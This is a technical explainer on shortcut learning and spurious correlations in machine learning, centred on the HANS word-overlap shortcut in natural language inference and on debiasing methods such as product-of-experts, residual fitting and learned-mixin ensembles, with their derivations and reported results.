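# Reducing shortcut learning by changing the training or changing the data: biased auxiliary models, ensembles, contrastive learning, filtering and augmentation

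## What shortcuts are and how the two families of remedies differ

Shortcut learning is a failure of generalisation in machine learning. A model relies on a feature, called a shortcut, that predicts the label in its training data but is not part of the task, and its accuracy drops on data where that feature stops predicting the label. Papers also use the terms spurious correlations, dataset bias and the Clever Hans effect, the last named after a horse that seemed to solve problems but was responding to its questioners' faces. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024), a survey from TU Darmstadt, collects cases from many fields, including pneumonia classifiers that relied on hospital identifiers and image classifiers that relied on a photographer's tag.

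Remedies fall into two families. Model-centric remedies change how the model learns, often with the help of a second, deliberately biased model. Data-centric remedies filter the training examples or add to them, then train the model as usual.

The Darmstadt survey also defines shortcuts formally. A task maps a set of input features, F_input, to a target. Only some of those features, F_relevant, bear on the task in the way its designer intends. Any correlation between the target and an input outside F_relevant is spurious, however strong it is, and a shortcut occurs when a model bases its decisions on such a correlation. Most papers on remedies use "shortcut" for the feature itself. What counts as a shortcut therefore depends on the intended task and can't be determined from statistics of the data alone. For example, a watery background is a shortcut if the task is to classify a bird by its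 body, but a good cue if the task is to classify its habitat.

*Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the same idea in terms of decision rules, where a decision rule is the relation between input and output that a trained network implements. In its toy example, a small network learns to tell stars from moons. The network easily classifies new pictures of the same kind, and the shortcut shows up only on a different set of test pictures. Nearly every paper on remedies therefore reports both in-distribution accuracy, measured on test data drawn the same way as the training data, and out-of-distribution accuracy, measured on test data where the shortcut no longer holds.

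### Word overlap in natural language inference

Much of the research on remedies uses one task, natural language inference. A system reads two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and decides whether the premise makes the hypothesis true (entailment), makes it false (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). For example, "The judge was paid by the actor" entails "The actor paid the judge".

The usual training set is MNLI, the Multi-Genre Natural Language Inference corpus. Williams, Nangia and Bowman (2017) released it in *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference*, with 433,000 sentence pairs from ten genres of written and spoken English. According to *The RepEval 2017 Shared Task* (2017), crowd workers wrote a hypothesis for each premise they were given, and the three labels are balanced. About 393,000 pairs are used for training. The "matched" test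 set comes from the same five genres as the training data and the "mismatched" set from the other five, but the hypotheses in both were written by the same procedure.

That procedure probably created the shortcut. In *Shortcut Learning of Large Language Models in Natural Language Understanding*, Du, He and colleagues (2022) point out that entailed hypotheses are shorter on average than neutral ones, which suggests that workers often wrote them by deleting words from the premise. In the resulting data, a hypothesis that uses only words from the premise is usually entailed.

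McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs with complete word overlap and found that 2,158 are labeled entailment and 261 are not. The first group are aligned examples, on which the shortcut gives the correct label, and the second are conflicting examples, on which it gives a wrong one. Other papers call them majority and minority examples.

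McCoy and colleagues then built a test set, HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems), around three versions of the shortcut:

- Lexical overlap: the premise entails any hypothesis built from its words. This fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor" and "The doctor paid the actor".
- Subsequence: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. This fails on "The doctor near the actor danced" and "The actor danced".
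- Constituent: the premise entails any complete phrase in its parse tree. This fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran" and "The artist slept".

For each version, HANS has five templates on which the heuristic gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one. Each template generates 1,000 pairs, for a total of 30,000. The pairs have only two labels, entailment and non-entailment. The vocabulary was chosen so that any noun could plausibly be the subject or object of any verb, which keeps a model from relying on plausibility.

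BERT-base, a leading language model of the time, scored 84% on the MNLI test set after fine-tuning, which means training the pretrained network further on MNLI. On the HANS pairs whose label is entailment, it scored 95%, 99% and 98% for the three heuristics. On the pairs whose label is non-entailment, it scored 16%, 4% and 16%, where random guessing would give 50%. It scored 0% on pairs that swapped the subject and object ("The doctor saw the lawyer", "The lawyer saw the doctor"). People also find HANS harder than MNLI, but they make different errors. Crowd workers averaged 76%, with almost the same score on both labels, and three linguists averaged 97%.

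A single HANS accuracy is therefore easy to misread. BERT's six scores average about 55%, close to chance, because it answers "entailment" nearly every time. Min, Yang and Wein (2025), in *When Does Meaning Backfire?*, repeated the experiment over ten runs and obtained 84% on MNLI and 52% on HANS; their BERT-base models predicted entailment for 94.7% of the HANS pairs. Scores on the conflicting pairs also vary widely between training runs. *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5% for BERT-base on the non-entailed overlap pairs, with a spread of 9.8 points either way, so a ten-point gain on them in one run may not come from the remedy.

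Newer models do better on HANS. Du and colleagues cite a gain of around 20 points from replacing BERT-base with RoBERTa-base, a model of similar size with a different pretraining recipe. They note that BERT-base models trained with remedies had stayed below 70%. Min and colleagues tested GPT-4o in 2025 with no worked examples in the prompt, and it scored 91% on MNLI and 82% on HANS. These results are not fully comparable, because GPT-4o was not fine-tuned on MNLI, and models seem to pick up the shortcut during fine-tuning. Du and colleagues describe work in which RoBERTa-large was robust to the overlap heuristic when simply prompted, but adopted it as it was trained on more labelled pairs.

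### The other tests

Four more pairings of a training set with a known shortcut recur in the literature.

- FEVER is a fact-verification dataset: given a claim and a piece of evidence, a model answers that the evidence supports the claim, refutes it or is insufficient. Words in the claim alone often give the label away. *Towards Debiasing Fact Verification Models* (2019) introduced a symmetric test set in which every claim appears with evidence for it and with evidence against it, so that a model reading only the claim can do no better than chance. One FEVER-trained classifier fell from 81.8% to 58.7%.
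- QQP, the Quora Question Pairs, asks whether two questions are duplicates, and the shortcut is again word overlap. Zhang, Baldridge and He (2019), in *PAWS*, assembled 108,463 pairs with high overlap that may or may not be paraphrases, such as "flights from New York to Florida" and "flights from Florida to New York". Models trained on existing data scored under 40%. *Mind the Trade-off* (2020) reports duplicates and non-duplicates separately on the QQP part of PAWS, for the same reason that HANS needs splitting by label.
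- Waterbirds, a benchmark associated with *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (2019), has pictures of landbirds and waterbirds against land or water. *Group Distributionally Robust Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives the sizes: 4,795 training images, 1,199 for validation and 5,794 for testing, with the unusual pairings rare. Two labels and two backgrounds make four groups, and the standard score is worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on whichever group does worst. The labels contain errors: according to *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025), three species marked as waterbirds are landbirds.
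- CivilComments consists of online comments with toxicity labels, and the shortcut is the mention of a demographic group, such as a religion or a gender.

### Why ordinary training prefers shortcuts

Ordinary training, which papers call empirical risk minimisation or ERM, looks for the model parameters θ that minimise the average loss over all N training examples:

L(θ) = (1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

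Here f_θ(x_i) is the model's prediction for example i, y_i is the correct label, and ℓ measures the error. Every example counts equally, so rare exceptions have little effect on the total loss. MNLI has 392,702 training pairs, and a model that got all 261 conflicting overlap pairs wrong would lose less than 0.07 percentage points of training accuracy. It could lose even less, because McCoy and colleagues found that 133 of the 261 have a negation in the premise that is missing from the hypothesis ("I don't care", "I care"). A second shortcut, predicting contradiction from negation, would get those pairs right. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning* (Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller, 2025) makes the general point that ordinary training gives models an incentive to use whatever works for the majority of examples.

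In the extreme case, the training data contain no exceptions, and the loss is the same for both rules. Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training*, constructed such a case with 200 arithmetic examples of the form (y − 2, y + 2, y), where y is the answer. Adding 2 to the first number gives the right answer on every training example, and so does subtracting 2 from the second. On a test input such as (17, 5), the rules give 19 and 3. After ordinary fine-tuning, Llama 3.1 8B followed the first rule on 65.3% of test inputs and the second on 34.7%.

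A more realistic experiment in the same paper suggests that larger and newer models are still vulnerable to shortcuts when they are fine-tuned. The models had to choose among five diagnoses for a synthetic patient. Some training cases included an early suggestion of the diagnosis, which was correct 70% of the time and added no clinical evidence. With ordinary fine-tuning, the Llama model scored 65.8% on cases without a suggestion and 37.0% on the same cases with a misleading one.

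The harm a correlation does depends on its strength. Stojnić, Ramos and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Invisible Shortcuts* on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, using a cue that people can hardly see. They assigned one JPEG compression setting to each class and varied the share of images that received their class's setting. Weak correlations did not noticeably hurt a ResNet-50 classifier's performance on the original test images, but strong ones did, and the model's predictions increasingly depended on the compression.

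Frequency is only part of the explanation, because networks also favour simple features. Stojnić and colleagues cite evidence that a network will rely on a simple spurious feature even when a more informative but more complex one is available. Part of the reason is the usual loss, the cross-entropy −log p, where p is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. The gradient of this loss with respect to the model's output scores shrinks towards zero as p approaches 1. Once an easy feature has pushed p close to 1 on the aligned examples, the model learns almost nothing more from them, which theorists call gradient starvation. The few conflicting examples still affect training, but the Darmstadt survey notes that a large network can memorise them one by one without learning the intended rule.

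Models also tend to learn shortcuts early in training. Du and colleagues report that reading-comprehension models learned them within the first few training iterations, and that this influenced what the models explored afterwards. Several remedies depend on this tendency, because a model that stops training early, or is too small to learn much, should pick up the shortcut and little else. But the Darmstadt survey cites datasets on which models prefer the spurious feature even though it is no easier to learn, and others where the relevant features are noisier than the shortcut. The theory behind the tendency comes from networks with one or two layers, and Du and colleagues consider it unexplained in large language models.

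McCoy and colleagues found evidence that both the model and the data are at fault. A model that processes sentences as parse trees did somewhat better on parts of HANS than two others trained on the same data, so architecture matters. But BERT failed every subject-object swap even though other tests had shown that it can track subjects and verbs. This points to the data, since MNLI never made clear that this information was relevant to inference. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like pairs to the training set, about 8% of its size, BERT's accuracy rose to practically 100% on all six parts of HANS, and its MNLI accuracy went from 84.1% to 84.4%. The improvement did not always generalize, however. When they withheld the entailed passives from the added pairs, BERT scored 0% on them, probably because the many non-entailed passives still in the training set had taught it a new shortcut,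 which was to treat a passive premise as a sign of non-entailment.

### The two-way division

The division into model-centric and data-centric remedies follows from that double diagnosis, and papers that use it define it in similar ways. *AutoCAD* (Wen, Zhu and colleagues, 2022) describes model-centric methods as reducing reliance on spurious features during training, and data-centric methods as reducing the spurious features in the dataset, with no extra modules or training objectives. *When and Why Does Bias Mitigation Work?* (Ravichander, Stacey and Rei, 2023) defines data-centric procedures as those that manipulate the input data "before running a standard model training procedure", and model-centric ones as those that modify the architecture, the optimisation or the training procedure. Du and colleagues organise their review under the same two headings.

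The table lists the main methods by what they change and shows how each of the three papers classifies them. A dash means the paper does not classify the method.

| Method | What it changes | Du and colleagues | Ravichander and colleagues | Wen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | Which examples stay in the training set | data | data | data |
| Augmentation, including counterfactual examples | Adds new or edited examples | data | data | data |
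| Reweighting | How much each example counts in the loss | data | model | model |
| Worst-group training | Minimises the loss of the worst group instead of the average | data | model | – |
| Splitting data into environments | Favours features that stay predictive across subsets of the data | data | – | – |
| Product of experts | Combines the main model's probabilities with a biased model's during training | model | model | model |
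| Confidence regularisation | Softens the target probabilities of examples the shortcut already predicts | model | model | model |
| Adversarial training | Penalises internal representations that reveal the shortcut | model | model | – |
| Contrastive learning | Pulls the representations of chosen pairs together and pushes others apart | model | – | – |

### The disputed border

Most rows are uncontroversial, but papers disagree about where reweighting belongs, and the disagreement extends well beyond these three. The Darmstadt survey places it at the level of the model, while Stojnić and colleagues, writing about vision, count it as data-centric. *Mitigating Shortcut Learning via Feature Disentanglement in Medical Imaging* (Müller and Berens, 2026) also counts it as data-centric, in a family that covers changes made to the data or "by a data sampling strategy".

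Reweighting examples could count as a change to either the model or the data. It keeps the same examples but changes the loss, so by the wording of Ravichander and colleagues it belongs with the model. But giving an example twice the weight has the same effect on the average loss as including it twice, which would be a change to the data.

The algebra favours neither. Write the loss with a weight w_i for each example:

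L_w(θ) = Σ w_i ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

Ordinary training sets every w_i to 1/N. Reweighting lowers w_i for examples where the shortcut already gives the right answer. Filtering is a form of reweighting that sets w_i to 0 for the examples it removes and gives the rest equal weights, yet all three papers in the table call it data-centric. Du and colleagues mention that reweighting can use soft or hard weights and, consistent with this, group it with filtering.

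Filtering and weighting still differ in practice, despite the algebra. A filtered dataset is smaller, so it takes less compute to train on, and other people can use it to train different models with standard code. Weights can change during training, whereas a filter applied once beforehand is fixed. But timing doesn't clearly separate data remedies from training remedies either. The Darmstadt survey classes several augmentation methods as data remedies even though they alter examples throughout training, for instance by randomly changing labels in each batch. Müller and Berens even put invariant risk minimisation, the best-known method based on environments, under the model in their introduction and under data in their review of related work.

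Other authors add classes instead of moving the border. *Shortcut Learning in In-Context Learning* (Song, Li and colleagues, 2024) surveys language models that pick up a task from examples in the prompt. It adds a prompt-centric class for methods that rewrite the prompt and leave the training data and parameters unchanged. The Darmstadt survey has three levels (dataset, model and inference time) with many subdivisions. *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation* (2025) splits the model-centric family into techniques applied during training and techniques applied afterwards, such as pruning, which help when the original training data are no longer available. Müller and Berens still use the two-way division to organise their 2026 benchmark, and their best models belong to both families because they rebalance the data and also separate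 the shortcut from the task inside the network.

### Two questions to ask of any method

Because the family name reveals so little about a method, it is more useful to describe the method by what it changes and what its user must know about the shortcut beforehand. The table shows what the methods change. What the user must know falls into roughly three categories.

The most demanding methods need a shortcut label for every training example. Worst-group training on Waterbirds, for example, requires someone to record the background of each picture. Less demanding methods need only a description of the shortcut. A researcher who knows that many MNLI labels can be predicted from the hypothesis alone can train a biased model on hypotheses without annotating any examples. The least demanding methods don't require knowing the particular shortcut and rely on a general assumption, usually that shortcuts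 are easy and that a weak model will learn them. According to the Darmstadt survey, researchers who detect shortcuts this way rarely state their assumptions, which makes it hard to judge where a method will work.

Both families include methods that require knowing the shortcut in advance and methods that do not. Among data-centric remedies, the HANS-like pairs of McCoy and colleagues require detailed knowledge of the shortcut, down to the sentence templates. Adversarial filtering, also data-centric, removes examples that a committee of baseline models can solve too easily, and nobody has to identify what makes them easy. Among model-centric methods, early versions of product of experts used a biased model designed around a known shortcut, while Wen and colleagues cite later work that estimates the degree of shortcut in each example without prior knowledge of the shortcut.

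Knowing which shortcut to target does not make a remedy safe, because a method aimed at one shortcut leaves the others in place. In controlled tests, Ravichander and colleagues found that a model steered away from a known shortcut can come to rely more heavily on another that nobody was monitoring. Data-centric methods have a similar problem. Du and colleagues warn that a refined dataset may still contain statistical patterns that people find hard to spot.

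## Training the main model in an ensemble with a biased model

If a researcher knows which shortcut a dataset contains, they can use a second, biased model to discourage the main model from learning it. Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, and He, Zha and Wang (2019), in *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual*, developed this method concurrently. The researcher first trains the biased model to predict the label from the shortcut alone, then freezes its parameters. Next, the researcher trains the main model, which sees the whole input, in an ensemble with the biased model. The loss measures the error of their combined prediction. Because the biased model already supplies what the shortcut predicts, learning the shortcut again in the main model would do little to reduce the loss. At test time the researcher uses the main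 model alone.

### Building the biased model

The simplest way to build a biased model is to withhold part of the input. In natural language inference, the biased model receives the hypothesis but not the premise. A BERT classifier that He and colleagues built this way scored 52.5% on MNLI, where always guessing the most common label would score 35.4%. For fact verification, the biased model receives only the claim. In visual question answering, where a model answers questions about an image, Clark and colleagues gave their biased model only the question's type, which was one of 65, such as "What color is".

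A biased model given only one of the two sentences can't capture word overlap, because overlap is a relation between them. Clark and colleagues therefore gave a linear classifier five hand-chosen features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all its words appear in the premise, what share of them do, and two measures of the distance between the word vectors of the two sentences. They also made the classifier give neutral and contradiction equal probability, so that it mainly learned to separate entailment from the other two labels.

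A third approach is to select the biased model's training examples. *Beyond Perceptual Shortcuts* (2026) studies small models that answer questions about videos, such as what would happen without the yellow ball. Sometimes the correct answer describes a collision that actually happens in the video, so a model can answer without counterfactual reasoning. Training the biased model on only those questions makes it specialise in this shortcut.

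A biased model can also hurt the main model by being too accurate. One of He and colleagues' biased models represented each sentence as an unordered bag of words and scored 81.2% on SNLI, an older inference dataset built from image captions. Words carry much of a sentence's meaning, so this model captured legitimate evidence along with the shortcuts, and training put less pressure on the main model to learn that evidence. ESIM, a recurrent network, fell from 88.0% to 62.3% on the ordinary SNLI test after training with the bag-of-words model, but only to 86.3% with the hypothesis-only model. BERT fell less with the bag-of-words model, from 90.8% to 84.7%.

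### The product of experts

For a given example, let p_c be the main model's probability for class c and b_c the biased model's. The simplest ensemble multiplies them and rescales the results so that they sum to one:

p̂_c = p_c b_c / Σ_k p_k b_k

This is a product of experts, a technique from a 2002 paper by Geoffrey Hinton. The training loss is −log p̂_y, where y is the correct label. An equivalent form is p̂ = softmax(log p + log b), where softmax turns a list of scores into probabilities.

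Clark and colleagues justify the formula with an assumption about the data. Split the input x into the shortcut features x_b and everything else, x_r, and assume that the two are independent once the label is known. In the overlap case, this means that among entailed pairs, the amount of word overlap carries no information about the rest of the evidence. Then:

1. p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) p(x_b | c, x_r), by Bayes' rule.
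2. The last factor equals p(x_b | c), by the independence assumption.
3. p(x_b | c) ∝ p(c | x_b) / p(c), by Bayes' rule again.

Together these give:

p(c | x) ∝ p(c | x_r) · p(c | x_b) / p(c)

Ordinary training estimates the left side, and the biased model estimates p(c | x_b). If the product of the two models matches the left side, the main model must estimate the remaining factor, p(c | x_r), which is the prediction without the shortcut. This indirect method is necessary because researchers usually cannot construct x_r itself. For example, they cannot remove the word overlap from a pair of sentences and keep their meaning.

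The ensemble formula leaves out the class frequency p(c). This makes no difference on MNLI, where the three labels are equally common, and in visual question answering Clark and colleagues wanted to remove the preference for common answers anyway.

### How the gradient changes

The main model computes a score, or logit, z_k for each class and turns the scores into probabilities with a softmax. The gradient of the ensemble loss with respect to a logit is

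∂L/∂z_k = p̂_k − 1[k = y]

where 1[k = y] is 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others. Ordinary training has the same gradient with p_k in place of p̂_k. The only change is that the combined probability decides how much there is left to learn.

With two classes, a main model might give the correct label a probability of 0.5. If the biased model gives that label 0.9, the combined probability is (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1) = 0.9, and the gradient on the correct label's logit has size 0.1. If the biased model gives it 0.1, the combined probability is 0.1 and the gradient has size 0.9. Ordinary training would give a gradient of size 0.5 in both cases. Here, an example that conflicts with the bias therefore produces a gradient nine times as large as one that aligns with it.

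This ratio cancels the shortcut. Suppose the shortcut is right on 90 of every 100 training examples, so the biased model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.9. The 90 aligned examples push the main model towards that label with a force of 90 × 0.1 = 9, and the 10 conflicting examples push it away with a force of 10 × 0.9 = 9. The forces balance, so the main model gains nothing from the shortcut. Under ordinary training, the forces would be 45 and 5.

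The main model trains as usual when the biased model gives every label equal probability, and it gets no gradient when the biased model is certain of the correct label. He and colleagues showed the effect of this by adding a label's name to each SNLI hypothesis. The added label was correct in a chosen share of the training examples and random in the test examples. When the share was 90%, ordinary models lost about 20% in accuracy, while models trained with a hypothesis-only biased model lost at most about 5%. When it was 100%, both kinds of model guessed at random, the ensemble-trained ones because they had no gradient to learn from. He and colleagues conclude that only new or altered data can help in that case.

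### Residual fitting

He et al. derived the same ensemble as an alternative to the cruder remedy of deleting every example that the biased model gets right. Deletion leaves a training set in which the shortcut is consistently wrong. When they deleted examples using hand-made overlap features, BERT's accuracy on MNLI fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. The model also now did badly on the entailed pairs in HANS, the test set of high-overlap pairs, which suggests it had learned the shortcut in reverse.

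Their method, which they call DRiFt, keeps all the examples and trains the main model on the biased model's residual, meaning the part of the target that the biased model fails to predict. In practice it adds the two models' logits and computes the usual loss on the sum:

p̂ = softmax(z_biased + z_main)

Adding logits multiplies probabilities, so this method is equivalent to the product of experts. In He and colleagues' analysis, the loss for each example equals, apart from a constant, the main model's ordinary loss plus log Σ_k b_k p_k. The added term is larger when the two models put their probability on the same classes, so training encourages the main model to differ from the biased one while still predicting the label.

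Residual fitting with the same overlap features kept BERT's accuracy on MNLI at 81.7%. On HANS, He and colleagues report F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 on the non-entailed pairs rose from 7.8 to 70.9 for lexical overlap, from 0.4 to 41.2 for subsequences and from 11.9 to 61.0 for constituents. F1 on the entailed pairs also rose, by 5 to 10 points. The hypothesis-only biased model, which cannot use overlap, helped less on subsequences and constituents, where F1 on the non-entailed pairs reached 23.7 and 40.8.

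### The learned mixin and its entropy penalty

The independence assumption is often false, and Clark and colleagues built a test called Dependent to measure how much harm this does. They added a token to the start of each MNLI hypothesis and another to the end. In 80% of the training examples, the first token indicated the correct label with 90% probability, and the last token was "0". In the other 20%, the first token was random and the last was "1". The main model received both tokens, but the biased model received only the first, so its predictions were just as confident when that token was random.

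The plain product over-corrected. A last token of "1" signaled that the biased model's prediction would be baseless, so the main model learned to subtract that prediction to keep the combined output accurate. It kept doing so at test time, when there was no biased prediction to cancel. On these examples, the main model gave the class indicated by the first token an average probability of 22.5%, when an unbiased model would give it 33%.

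Clark and colleagues' repair, the learned mixin, lets the main model decide for each example how far to trust the biased one:

p̂ = softmax(log p + g(x) log b)

The weight g(x) is computed from the main model's last hidden layer, h, as softplus(w · h), with a learned vector w. The softplus function, log(1 + e^u), keeps the weight positive, so the model cannot invert the biased prediction. When g(x) = 1, the formula is the plain product, and when g(x) = 0, the main model trains alone. On the Dependent test, g(x) settled at 0.00 when the first token was random and averaged 1.91 otherwise. The main model then gave the indicated class a probability of 34.5%, close to the correct value of one third.

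The new weight introduces a new fault. The main model can learn the shortcut itself and set g(x) to zero everywhere, which brings back ordinary training. To prevent this, Clark and colleagues add a penalty to the loss:

R = λ H(softmax(g(x) log b))

H is the entropy, which is highest when the probabilities are even, and λ sets the penalty's strength. A weight near zero makes the biased model's contribution nearly even, which increases the penalty. On a reading-comprehension task, g(x) averaged 0.13 without the penalty and 5.16 with it.

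The penalty stops the weight from collapsing but does not restore the theoretical guarantee. *Uncertainty Calibration for Ensemble-Based Debiasing Methods* (Xiong, Chen and colleagues, 2021) shows that with an accurate biased model, the plain product's optimum is p(c | x_r), but that this no longer holds once the weight is trainable. Clark and colleagues' follow-up, *Learning to Model and Ignore Dataset Bias with Mixed Capacity Ensembles* (2020), instead enforces conditional independence during training. Out-of-distribution accuracy was 1 to 5 points higher on three tests than with the same ensemble without that constraint.

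### Results on artificial shortcuts

Clark and colleagues compared these ensembles with reweighting, which multiplies each example's loss by one minus the biased model's probability for the correct label. The table gives the accuracy of the main model, a recurrent network, on three artificial versions of MNLI, with out-of-distribution accuracy first and in-distribution second. The last row is an upper bound from training on data in which the added tokens are random.

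| Training | Indicator | Excluder | Dependent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 69.4 / 86.5 | 68.1 / 83.6 | 63.2 / 87.9 |
| Reweighting | 75.4 / 82.7 | 70.4 / 83.3 | 69.8 / 85.5 |
| Product of experts | 76.3 / 81.3 | 77.3 / 80.4 | 71.9 / 85.0 |
| Learned mixin | 76.3 / 81.4 | 77.8 / 78.9 | 75.8 / 77.7 |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | 76.8 / 77.7 | 77.9 / 78.6 | 75.8 / 76.7 |
| No shortcut in the data | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 | 78.9 / 78.9 |

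In the Indicator test, the added token matches the correct label 80% of the time, and every remedy works fairly well. In the Excluder test, the token matches the correct label only 3% of the time, so a model can use it to rule out one class. On this test, reweighting gains 2 points and the product method gains 9.

The difference comes from how much of the biased model's prediction each method uses. The biased model gives the ruled-out class a probability of about 0.03 and the other two about 0.485 each. Reweighting uses only the probability of the correct label, which is one of those two classes in 97% of the examples. Nearly every example therefore gets the same weight, about 0.5, and training barely changes. The product uses all three probabilities. The next table shows the gradients for one such example when the main model still gives each class a probability of one third.

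| Training | Correct class | Other plausible class | Ruled-out class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | up 0.67 | down 0.33 | down 0.33 |
| Reweighting | up 0.34 | down 0.17 | down 0.17 |
| Product of experts | up 0.52 | down 0.49 | down 0.03 |

Reweighting halves every gradient but keeps their proportions, so the main model still learns to rule out the class that the token names. Training with the product nearly removes the gradient for ruling out that class, so almost all of the gradient goes into telling the two plausible classes apart, which requires reading the sentences.

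Some later work blurs this distinction. *Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (Mathew, 2026) divides each example's loss by a power of the biased model's highest probability, rather than multiplying the two models' probabilities. This reweighting also down-weights examples on which the biased model is confidently wrong, which the product would emphasise.

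### Results on existing test sets

Clark and colleagues then tested harder cases, in which the shortcut came from how people had built the dataset. The table again lists out-of-distribution results before in-distribution results.

| Test | Ordinary | Reweighting | Product | Learned mixin | With entropy penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VQA-CP v2 | 39.18 / – | 40.06 / – | 39.93 / – | 48.69 / – | 52.05 / – |
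| HANS, BERT-base | 62.40 / 84.24 | 69.19 / 83.54 | 67.92 / 82.97 | 64.00 / 84.29 | 66.15 / 83.97 |
| HANS, recurrent network | 50.58 / 78.73 | 52.85 / 77.03 | 53.69 / 76.63 | 51.65 / 78.05 | 53.35 / 74.50 |
| Adversarial SQuAD | 42.54 / 80.61 | 41.55 / 80.59 | 47.17 / 78.63 | 42.25 / 80.39 | 51.84 / 75.94 |
| TriviaQA-CP, locations | 41.23 / 59.27 | 40.14 / 59.18 | 44.42 / 60.02 | 41.15 / 61.64 | 47.77 / 57.74 |
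| TriviaQA-CP, people | 39.69 / 55.26 | 39.96 / 55.38 | 40.58 / 55.20 | 41.31 / 56.08 | 44.37 / 54.83 |

VQA-CP is a visual question-answering dataset in which the common answers to each type of question differ between the training and test sets. For example, the most common answer to "What sport" questions is "tennis" in training and "skiing" in the test. The plain product barely helped, probably because the question type predicts the answer well for some questions and not at all for others. The learned mixin adjusts the biased model's weight for each question. For questions that begin "Is this a", the biased model gives "no" the highest probability. Its learned weight was 4.65 for "Is this a black bear?" and 0.00 for "Is this a photo or painting?". The earlier adversarial methods that Clark and colleagues list had reached an accuracy of at most 42.33%.

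The 13-point gain to 52.05% needs qualifying because Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the entropy penalty on the test set, as earlier work had done. Their biased model also used the feature whose link to the answers the dataset's makers had altered. *On the Value of Out-of-Distribution Testing* (2020) makes the same criticism of almost all published methods for VQA-CP, which researchers designed for its particular test set. Clark and colleagues give no in-distribution score for this task, but a survey, *Robust Visual Question Answering* (2023), shows accuracy on the ordinary VQA v2 validation set falling from 63.83% to 55.99% with the learned mixin and entropy penalty.

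Adversarial SQuAD tests reading comprehension with passages that each contain an extra sentence resembling the question but not answering it. The scores in the table are F1. The biased model ranked sentences by the words they shared with the question. In the version shown, it ignored pronouns and numbers, because the inserted sentences never share those with the question. When the biased model didn't use this detail about the test, the best gain fell from 9.3 points to 5.8, and in-distribution F1 dropped further, to 74.14. The ensemble's benefit thus depends on how precisely the researcher can describe the shortcut.

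Clark and colleagues built TriviaQA-CP by withholding all questions about people, or all questions about locations, from training and then testing on them. It is the only natural task where robustness improved with little loss of in-distribution accuracy.

With BERT, reweighting beat every ensemble on HANS. Clark and colleagues noticed large differences between runs and speculate that the ensembles increased these differences. Their results by label, averaged here over the three heuristics, also show a trade-off between accuracy on the two labels that isn't visible in the overall scores.

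| BERT-base on HANS | Entailed pairs | Non-entailed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.4 | 26.4 |
| Reweighting | 77.7 | 60.6 |
| Product of experts | 64.7 | 71.2 |
| Learned mixin | 98.1 | 29.9 |
| Learned mixin with entropy penalty | 96.1 | 36.2 |

The product gained 5.5 points overall, gaining 45 points on the non-entailed pairs but losing 34 on the entailed ones. On entailed pairs with lexical overlap it scored 53.7%, barely above chance. The main model no longer predicts entailment from overlap alone, but it now misclassifies many entailed pairs.

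### Overconfident biased models

One explanation for such over-correction is that the biased model overstates how reliable the shortcut is. In the earlier example, the shortcut is right on 90 of 100 examples. If the biased model gives the shortcut's label a probability of 0.99 instead of 0.9, the aligned examples push with a force of 90 × 0.01 = 0.9 and the conflicting ones with 10 × 0.99 = 9.9. The forces balance only when the main model gives that label a probability of about 0.08, so it treats the shortcut as evidence for the opposite answer. Clark and colleagues' overlap classifier may have had this fault, since they trained it with equal total weight on entailment and non-entailment, although only a third of MNLI pairs are entailed.

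Xiong and colleagues proved a general version of this result for two balanced classes. Once the biased model's calibration error (the gap between its predicted probabilities and the actual frequencies) exceeds a threshold, a larger error makes the main model agree less often with the correct rule. They also explain the in-distribution losses by showing that the main model departs from the best in-distribution answer exactly when the biased model gives that answer a higher probability than the full evidence supports. For example, if the full evidence makes a label 80% likely and the biased model gives it 90%, dividing the first probability by the second gives about 0.89 for that label and 2 for the alternative (20% divided by 10%), so the main model favours the alternative.

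To fix this, they recalibrate the biased model before freezing it. One method divides its logits by a learned constant, and a more flexible one, Dirichlet calibration, fits a linear transformation of its log-probabilities. Over five runs of a BERT classifier, Dirichlet calibration raised the product's HANS accuracy from 68.1% to 70.7% and its MNLI accuracy from 82.8% to 84.1%, close to the 84.2% from ordinary training. The HANS gain is within the spread between runs, which was 3.4 points before calibration. The gain on FEVER's symmetric test, from 62.0% to 65.9%, is clearer. Calibration did not help the learned mixin on HANS, and results on image classification were inconsistent.

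### Training both models at once

The two-stage procedure requires a separate training run for the biased model. Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020), in *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, avoided this by training both models together. The biased model can then be a small classifier that shares the main model's sentence encoder and learns from its own loss, while the main model learns from the loss on the product of the two models' predictions. They block the gradient of the biased classifier's loss before it reaches any shared parameters, because it would otherwise train the encoder to pick out the shortcut.

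Joint training with a biased model that received only the claim raised BERT's accuracy on FEVER's symmetric test from 56.49% to 66.25%, without reducing accuracy on the ordinary development set (85.99% before, 86.46% after). On HANS, accuracy rose from 61.88% to 66.31%. This is close to Clark and colleagues' 67.92%, but the correction was milder. Averaged over the three heuristics, accuracy stayed at 96% on entailed pairs and rose only from 25% to 37% on non-entailed pairs.

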